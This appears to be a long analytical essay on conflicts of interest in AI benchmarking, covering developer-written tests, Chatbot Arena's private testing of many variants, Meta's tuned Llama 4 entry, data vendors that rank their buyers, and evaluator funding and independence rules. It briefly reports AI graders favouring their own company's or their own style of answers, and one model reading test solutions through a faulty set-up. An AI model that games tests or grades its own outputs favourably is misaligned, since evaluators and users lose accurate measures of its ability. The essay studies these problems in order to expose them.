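When a benchmark is released may also matter. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a safety test for mental health chatbots, warns that a company can release a model and a benchmark together to make the model look better than its competitors. If the new model ranks first, the paper says, the developer probably had access to the test during training and optimised for it. It accepts that a joint release can be justified, for example when a model has a new ability that no existing test covers. VERA-MH's creators did not release it alongside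 a product, so they could easily meet this standard.

### The Rosetta Stone study

Ho and colleagues' capability scores also allow a broader test. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = *σ*(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models.

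The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, about one unit below GPT-5. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To look for signs of gaming, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score and those on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. This left nine reported benchmarks to compare with ten unreported ones. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group.

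The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an extra 0.12 units would raise a model's score from 50% to 53%.

A difference this small could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and checked how often the estimates differed by at least as much. With different benchmarks anchoring the scale, the *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, meaning that random groups produced such a gap about one time in five. With so few benchmarks, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

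Even 0.12 units could affect a ranking, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. A model could move up several places if only its developer gained from the tests it reported, but the order would stay the same if every developer gained equally.

The study groups benchmarks by whether developers reported them, not by who wrote them, so it doesn't measure the advantage of writing a benchmark. The reported group includes FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, but also outsiders' benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer. The study also averages over all developers' models, so if OpenAI's models did unusually well on OpenAI's tests and everyone else's did unusually badly, the average might not change. The study had its own conflict of interest, because Google DeepMind funded it and employed two of its five authors.

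Ho and colleagues' results for individual benchmarks are more relevant to authorship. On SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI curated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its general capability, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On the image-based GeoBench, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took these results as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images. OpenAI's benchmark seems to have suited Anthropic's models particularly well.

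### Self-reported scores

Epoch AI found no significant differences between eight published GPQA Diamond scores and its own results, but that comparison tests whether it matters who runs a benchmark, not who writes it.

Epoch AI's significance test also probably overstated the uncertainty in the differences, so it could have missed real ones. It compared each difference with a standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, about what one would expect with only 198 questions. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy or hard set should affect both scores similarly. This doesn't show that any developer inflated its score, and the largest excess over Epoch AI's score was only 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

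Other research suggests that self-reported scores tend to be high. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compared the models' published scores on the MTEB benchmark with their scores across a range of prompts, and most of the published scores were above the median across prompts. A developer may cause this unintentionally by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

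*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research by Mai and Liang in which outside evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers' own evaluations. But if every developer inflates its scores by a similar amount on every benchmark, the inflation doesn't change the measured advantage of developers' models on their own benchmarks.

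### When AI models write the questions

Some researchers have measured whether AI models do better on questions written by themselves or by other models from the same company. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a software version meets a requirement. In one package system, for example, version 1.0.5 doesn't satisfy ">1", because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each proposed 60 of the 240 questions, and the other 60 came from official software tests. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to determine the correct ones, so no model could influence the marking.

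| Model | Questions from its own company's model | Questions from the other companies' models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 points |

No model did significantly better on its own company's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse (*p* = 0.02). But with only 60 questions per company, the standard error of GPT-4.1's gap is about 6 points, so the study would miss a true 15-point advantage about a third of the time.

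The pattern of gaps could also arise if Gemini wrote harder questions. If its questions were 14 points harder than the rest for every model, the Claude and GPT models would score 7 points higher on their own companies' questions without any favouritism, because Gemini wrote half of the other questions. The five gaps for the Claude and GPT models average 5.8 points. Chen and Liu compared each model only with itself, whereas the own-test formula would also subtract rivals' results on the same questions.

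*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use online tools, also found almost no effect on average. Models scored only 0.5 points better on tasks their own family had generated. Results for individual models varied widely, from 19 points worse for MiniMax's M3 to 28 points better for GPT-5.4 mini.

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did better on tasks generated by its own model family, by enough to affect the ranking. It solved 71.9% of those tasks on all three attempts, but only 46.4% of the others. Its overall score of 50.3% put it clearly in second place, and without those tasks it would have been level with the third-placed model. The figures imply that only about 15% of the tasks came from its own family. Z.ai didn't write the benchmark, so this advantage is a side effect of using AI to generate tasks rather than a company favouring itself.

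Models showed a much clearer bias when they both wrote and graded a test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which mainly used translation, each model ranked itself first relative to the consensus of the other models. Writing the test and grading it each added to the bias. One likely cause is that a model that is weak in a language writes repetitive, idiosyncratic text, which it then handles better than other models do. More varied source texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every model.

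These results apply only partly to developers' benchmarks. People wrote the questions for BrowseComp and GDPval, so a model's quirks can't have shaped them in the same way. But OpenAI used AI to produce some of HealthBench's conversations and to grade the replies, which is closer to the setup that caused the clearest bias.

### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

A developer can also decide when to retire its benchmark. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a bug report and the unfixed code, and must write a fix. It passes if its code satisfies two hidden sets of tests, one for the bug and one to check that everything else still works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of these problems, in August 2024, and developers soon made it a standard part of their launch announcements.

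On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. Its audit had found two main kinds of flaw. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the problem description. The tests for one bug report covered three faults, although the report described only one.

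OpenAI tested what its own and its rivals' models had memorised by giving GPT-5 the details of each problem and 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini recalled one fix down to the line numbers when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI acknowledged that the three models probably differed in ability, so the test doesn't show which company's training data was most contaminated.

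OpenAI deserves credit for publishing flaws in a benchmark it had curated and for beginning with the evidence against its own model. But Ho and colleagues estimate that the benchmark had favoured Claude models, so OpenAI wasn't giving up a test that especially suited its own models. An owner's power to retire a test could itself create a bias. If a developer drops its benchmarks when rivals pull ahead and keeps promoting the ones it wins, its models will seem to do well on its own tests even if every test was fair.

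There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, and the flaws were real. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because a faulty set-up let it read the solutions in the projects' version history.

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026. The best score on the test's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week it withdrew the recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

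Outsiders had also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro, though the timing might look convenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong contributor who had audited the whole set judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting this to the benchmark's maintainers.

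OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified had found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That audit examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed flaws in the rest. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the outside company's benchmark was more reliable.

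## How independent the outside evaluators are

Having an outside evaluator run a benchmark instead of the developer removes one conflict of interest but can introduce others. Some leaderboard operators sell services to the companies they rank. Non-profit evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and some of their donors have stakes in AI companies. These ties matter more as governments turn to outside testing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

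Ties between developers and evaluators are much easier to document than their effects on results. The best evidence of a changed result concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that let developers privately test many versions of a model before releasing one. Critics have also traced donations and job moves between developers and evaluators, but they haven't identified a score or finding that these ties changed.

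### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. No developer writes the questions or the marking scheme, and visitors submit new questions every day.

A simple average of win rates would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *π*<sub>*i*</sub> and assumes that

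P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*π*<sub>*i*</sub> + *π*<sub>*j*</sub>).

If models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. The formula also predicts that A beats C 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena converts the strengths into points on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

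The calculation assumes that the results are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the sample was biased. Using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, they found that a few developers tested many variants of a model under anonymous labels and then chose which one to make public. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 43 private variants, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and university laboratories had none.

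Singh and colleagues disclosed that they had a stake in the matter. Eight of the 13 authors worked for the developer Cohere or its research arm, and they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of their models to voters too rarely.

Arena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. At least four of Cohere's were part of Singh and colleagues' experiments, but the figure is still evidence against the idea that Arena was shutting out smaller companies. The figure doesn't address the problem that choosing among many variants can inflate a score.

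### The best of 27

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and releases the one that scores highest, the winning score is partly luck, because a few thousand votes can't measure a variant's quality exactly. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 2.0 × *s* above the true level.

The number of points gained by picking the best-scoring variant depends on *s*, the standard error of each variant's score. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 × *s* too high, which implies that *s* is about 5 points. Singh and colleagues measured the noise by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are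 95% margins, *s* was about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score | Gain with Arena's noise | Gain with the noise in the Cohere test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 × *s* | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 × *s* | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 × *s* | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 × *s* | 11 points | 24 points |

These gains reflect only a small difference in quality, since a model 10 points ahead of another wins only about 51% of their contests. But they can move a model up several places where the leaderboard is crowded. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

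Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave much larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes, and that it mixes luck with real differences between variants. Arena argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find variants that really are better.

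Arena is probably right that luck alone can't produce a 100-point gain. With 10 variants, the noise in the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times that in the Cohere test.

Arena also says, correctly, that the error fades as people vote on the released model, but it becomes small only well after the launch announcement. If 3,000 lucky votes stay in the total, a 10-point gain is still 6 points after 2,000 new votes (10 × 3,000 / 5,000) and takes 27,000 new votes to fall to 1 point.

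In another reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by this answer because developers could still test dozens of models, publish the best one and quietly withdraw the rest. He added that the public could learn something useful from the hidden scores about how well a developer is doing.

### Llama 4 and the taste of the voters

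Real differences between variants may matter more than luck, because a developer can tune a model to please Arena's voters. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, entering a different version from the one it released. The entered version went straight to second place, but users who tried the released version didn't find it better than models ranked below Maverick, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

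In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, said it would test the released version, and promised to update its policies.

Meta's Arena result is the clearest case of a leaderboard misleading people about a product, even though outsiders ran the leaderboard. Nothing suggests that Meta paid for its place or that Arena wanted to help it. Arena's rules let Meta submit a version of its model different from the one it released. More distance between the two organisations would not have prevented this, but a rule requiring the tested model to be the released one would have.

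Singh and colleagues showed on a smaller scale how much the choice of variant can matter. They entered two versions of another Cohere model. The versions had done about equally well in the company's own tests, but one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap could be noise, because the margins of error were 18 to 29 points.

Developers also learn what Arena's voters ask. When a company's model competes through the company's own servers, the company receives the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. This was partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. On their busiest days, one model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the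 small developer Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They evaluated each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
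|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how the same data would affect a model's rank on the live leaderboard. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but some benefit on the live leaderboard still seems likely for any developer that trains on the data. ArenaHard scores track Arena's rankings closely, and 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. The study doesn't show which developers trained on the data.

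### Arena as a business

Arena did not yet sell evaluations when Singh and colleagues did their study. It began in September 2025, offering developers and other businesses detailed reports on how its users rate their models. By June 2026, annualized revenue from this service had reached $100 million, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in a post to users (*$100M in eight months*). The revenue depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring, according to Constantin (2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). A developer unhappy with its ranking could therefore probably cut its spending fairly quickly.

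When LMArena launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Its ranking code and some of its data are public, which gives outsiders a way to check. There is no sign that paying customers rank higher than they should, but no published audit seems to have compared them with other developers.

Arena has changed several of the rules that Singh and colleagues criticised, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of April 2026. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which closes the loophole Meta used. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 inactive models when Arena officially listed only 47.

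The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena still sets no fixed limit on variants, and developers still get their results privately, along with the conversations to help them improve their models. Arena now marks any privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes" from after the release, without committing to a number. Its 2025 plan required 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants.

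### Companies that sell training data and rank the buyers

Data companies have a closer commercial tie to developers. Scale AI sells developers human-written training examples and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards. It keeps the SEAL questions private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from inspecting them for bias. Bansal and Maini (2025) pointed out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models.

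An outside evaluator that also supplies training data to the developers it ranks could distort a ranking in two ways. If it wants to keep a client, it has a reason to write questions that suit the client's model. Even if everyone is honest, the people who write the training examples may also judge the answers, and they may prefer models that have learned to write as they do.

Bansal and Maini tested the second possibility in a simulation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal Arena scores, stood in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' replies to 805 new requests.

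| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o rated the copies about equal, while Claude rated the one trained on its own answers clearly higher. On an Arena-style scale, that copy led by 81 points with Claude as the judge and trailed by 7 with GPT-4o.

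The result shows that a model can pick up a judge's preferences from training examples. It is weaker evidence about Scale, because AI models replaced the human staff, and AI graders are known to favour their own style. Professional writers may be more varied, or may judge other people's work by different standards from those they apply to their own. Bansal and Maini also noted that they did not see this bias in the SEAL rankings at the time.

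In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Any Scale ranking that includes Meta's models now compares a large shareholder's models with its competitors', which is closer to a developer running its own benchmark than to a supplier testing a customer.

The limited evidence doesn't suggest that Meta's stake in Scale has biased Scale's tests. OpenAI recommended Scale's SWE-Bench Pro eight months after Meta bought the stake, and when it later changed its mind, it complained about broken tasks rather than favouritism towards Meta. But this is only one benchmark, and OpenAI could inspect only its public part.

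### Epoch AI's other income

Epoch AI's best-known tie to an AI developer is its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI, but far more of its listed money comes from one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's grants since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the value of all donations with a published amount.

Relying on a single donor has its own risks, but it makes Epoch AI less dependent on any one developer. It's hard to say how much less, because the list names commercial clients but doesn't give the amounts they paid or their share of Epoch AI's income. Besides OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the clients include Anthropic, which paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

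Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which it says would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, and one benchmark score is unlikely to change their value much. But they give an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in that progress. Epoch AI doesn't name the companies on its funding page.

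Epoch AI's evaluation of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a useful test of whether paying an evaluator leads to a good score. xAI paid Epoch AI for the work and provided computing credits. Epoch AI did not sign a nondisclosure agreement, kept full editorial control, and published a score of 2% (one problem out of 48) on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Epoch AI followed xAI's advice on one setting, the maximum length of each reply. But when eight of the 48 attempts ran into errors on xAI's servers, Epoch AI generally counted those attempts as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight problems, it would have scored 19%. An evaluator trying to please its client could easily have left those problems out or delayed publication until the servers worked.

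Epoch AI published an unflattering score when it had a reason not to, which is better evidence of editorial independence than a promise. But one score doesn't prove that a client can never influence Epoch AI. A developer could also decide not to pay for another evaluation, and the public would have no way of knowing why.

### Access, donations and former colleagues

Evaluators can also depend on developers without selling them anything. METR, a non-profit that assesses what AI agents can do and how dangerous they might be, is funded by donations, but it needs models to test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free usage. A developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

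Of outside evaluators' informal ties to developers, only their dependence on developers for access clearly affects the quality of evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get restricted access to models, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation in its early trials with GPT-4 and Claude, and under a nondisclosure agreement it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR therefore asked people not to say that it had "audited" the models.

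These trials show a developer's power over what an evaluator can learn and publish. An evaluator might also soften its conclusions to get invited back, perhaps without noticing. The trials contain no evidence of this, but it would be much harder to detect.

Donations from developers' employees also tie evaluators to developers. METR was once willing to accept them, though not from senior decision-makers and only up to half of its funding. Its founder listed this in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

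Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, accepts donations from employees of AI developers and publishes the amounts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, and gives no funder editorial control. But the Anthropic donors' wealth probably depends partly on the company's success, so a critical report on Anthropic could be awkward for Transluce even if no donor commented on it.

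### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter calling on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It says an embedded evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. It also says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.

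Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are less independent than this suggests. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a philanthropy that funds AI safety, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the companies' inspectors.

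Bak-Coleman accepts that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares. The argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, so it doesn't depend on whether individuals are honest. Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

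By that test, Bak-Coleman has a good case for fuller disclosure. A reader would want to know that a third of an evaluator's money came from one developer's staff. But some ties are more worrying than others. Somebody who left a developer years ago and sold their shares has little to gain from a favourable report. They may know better than most where to look for problems, and may even be biased against the company. Somebody hoping for a job at a developer has a more direct reason to judge it favourably.

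People involved in the forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the forum's written standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard doesn't cover recent jobs or pending job offers, can't stop developers from using future access as leverage, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The post illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator who goes easy on his sister's company because he hopes to work there.

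That example is hypothetical because neither post identifies a real evaluation that was changed by a donor, a job offer or the hope of future access. Bak-Coleman links to the Cochrane review of drug trials, which could compare sponsored studies with others because researchers had published thousands of both. Nobody has a comparable set of AI evaluations, so the lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring. The influence of these ties could be negligible or about as large as in medicine, but there is too little published evidence to tell.

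## Rules for disclosure and independence

Evaluators, developers and governments can limit these conflicts of interest before they know how much the conflicts change scores. They could disclose sponsors, keep answers away from the company that paid for them, test models under supervision, or set standards for outside evaluators. Each safeguard addresses only some of the ways a developer can influence a result, and the choice of questions and marking criteria gets the least attention. AEF-1, the main standard for independent evaluators, mostly covers who runs a test, and no AI law in force seems to require a developer to disclose who wrote or paid for a benchmark it reports.

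### What disclosure does

After the FrontierMath affair, Epoch AI promised to disclose from the start who sponsors future benchmarks and what access those sponsors have to the data. Contributors probably gain the most from this promise, because they can refuse to write problems for a sponsor they dislike.

A developer's lead on its own benchmark is its true lead plus any bias. Disclosing the conflict of interest alerts readers to possible bias but doesn't give its size, so they can't correct the score. A reader who thinks a bias above 8 points is unlikely can still learn something from a 20-point lead, but almost nothing from a 1-point lead. Readers can also look for a rerun by somebody else.

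Disclosure costs little money, but a sponsor may not agree to it. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as a funder, so it can only keep its promise to disclose funding by turning down contracts that require such permission. It didn't specify a penalty for breaking the promise.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their potential conflicts. They also suggest borrowing a rule from finance, where firms must put barriers between divisions whose interests conflict. At a company like Scale AI, that could mean separating the staff who sell training data from the staff who rank the buyers' models.

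A barrier would help keep test questions from reaching customers, but it might not stop judges from favouring answers that suit their own taste. In Bansal and Maini's simulation, Claude favoured the model trained on its own answers even though the two imaginary data companies kept all information about the test out of the training data they sold. To prevent this, a company would also need different people to write the training data and judge the models, which would be expensive if it relies on scarce experts.

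*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a broader checklist, drawn from a survey of 28 earlier works. It covers the auditor's identity, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the resources the auditor had, the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. Developers could add these details to the model cards they already publish, along with a line naming each benchmark's author and funder.

### Separating the funder from the answers and the grading

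SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, has stricter rules on access than Epoch AI had for FrontierMath. It regularly tests models on a held-out set that it doesn't share with anyone. For the other private tasks it runs for developers, it withholds the solutions and scoring information. It reports only overall results, so a developer can't see which tasks its model failed. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find.

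These rules make it much harder to train on the answers or to fix failures one at a time. But a developer that can't see the solutions also can't find errors in them. OpenAI found such errors in FrontierMath in 2026. And whoever holds the answers can still write questions that favor a client.

A government agency with no AI models to sell may be a better custodian. But the first three tasks in NIST's programme of testing on private data all involve image analysis, so the programme can't yet replace a benchmark like FrontierMath or HealthBench.

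A written ban on training costs less than a new custodian. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was only verbal, whereas SecureBio's contracts forbid firms to train on any part of its evaluations. An evaluator can enforce a contract, though it would still struggle to prove a breach. A ban on training alone would also let a developer use the questions to choose between versions of a model, tune a scaffold, or commission close imitations.

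Giving every developer the questions would remove one company's advantage over its rivals, but all of them could then practice on the test. If access raised every model's score by ten points, the ranking would be right but the scores would be too high. Giving no developer the questions avoids both problems, though a developer may be less willing to fund a benchmark it can't use in its own research.

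Using graders from several companies can reduce self-preference, but the result depends on which models are on the panel. In Bansal and Maini's simulation, pooling GPT-4o's and Claude's votes gives the model trained on Claude's answers a 55% to 45% win. That result may or may not be more accurate than either judge's verdict alone, because that model could actually be better.

A majority vote of three graders gives more protection, since one company's grader can change the outcome only when the other two disagree. Suppose that grader wrongly accepts an extra 10% of the criteria for its own company's model, and the other two disagree on 20% of all criteria. If its errors are unrelated to their disagreements, the panel will wrongly accept only an extra 2%. But self-preference probably matters most in borderline cases, where the other graders are also likely to split, so the true figure would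 be between 2% and 10%. Three graders cost about three times as much as one, and they can't correct for a slanted rubric or a preference that all AI graders share.

Another proposal is to stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. An evaluator paid from this fund could publish a bad score without losing a client. The evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole for money, and whoever ran the fund would have a lot of power over which evaluators got work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body fund and accredit evaluators.

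### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. Content includes the questions, the answers and the procedure for scoring answers. Design means the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

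For the SAT, the American university entrance test, the College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, NIST's 2006 face recognition test ran every company's software on the same secret data.

If a benchmark's design were public but its questions hidden, critics could still object, for instance, that a health benchmark neglects emergencies. But they would have to trust the author that the questions follow the published design. Good evidence that a test works also takes a lot of work to gather, because somebody has to check whether models with high scores do better in practice.

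Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. In one model they cite, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. A developer that knows search questions count for 70% of the marks has reason to concentrate on search, but if the 70% is equally likely to go to synthesis, it has more reason to improve both skills. Random weighting can work better than any fully transparent scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

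That argument fails if the developer wrote the test, because the developer already knows the weights. Secrecy would then keep out critics and rivals but not the company with the conflict of interest. The Stanford proposal therefore helps against this kind of conflict only if someone other than the developer writes and holds the questions.

The proposal is also unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues include scoring criteria among the things to publish, but they put the answer keys, the rules for applying them and the formula for combining marks in the private part. On a test like HealthBench, these choices could slant the results. A test's author could publish the total weight of each topic and skill without revealing any questions, which would at least let readers see whether accuracy counted for more than completeness.

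### Supervised testing

Wohnig and colleagues try to keep questions secret by replacing them regularly and running the tests under supervision. In their scheme, PeerBench, a round of testing would go roughly as follows:

1. A network of validators writes and reviews the questions. Before releasing any, they commit to a hash of the questions and answers, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file even slightly would produce a different code.
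2. Each model answers the questions in the same sealed environment. The questions stay secret until then, and the platform logs and signs everything that goes in and out.
3. The validators reveal a random sample of the questions. Others compare the sample with the hashes and look for signs that anyone had seen the questions before. A proven leak leads to disqualification.
4. The validators retire a fixed share of the questions and write new ones. Researchers may get the old questions, but these never count towards a new score once they are public.

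Any serious team could enter by paying the computing costs. The scheme would stop developers from choosing their own scaffolds, and the hashes would stop authors from quietly changing an answer after seeing the scores. But a hash can't show that a question was fair. A validator could also pass questions to a developer, which Wohnig and colleagues try to deter with reputation scores and penalties. None of the scheme's seven principles requires a developer to publish a bad result.

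The sealed environment may be the hardest part to arrange. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually let outsiders copy their best models. If a model runs on its developer's servers instead, the developer receives the questions, so the environment isn't sealed.

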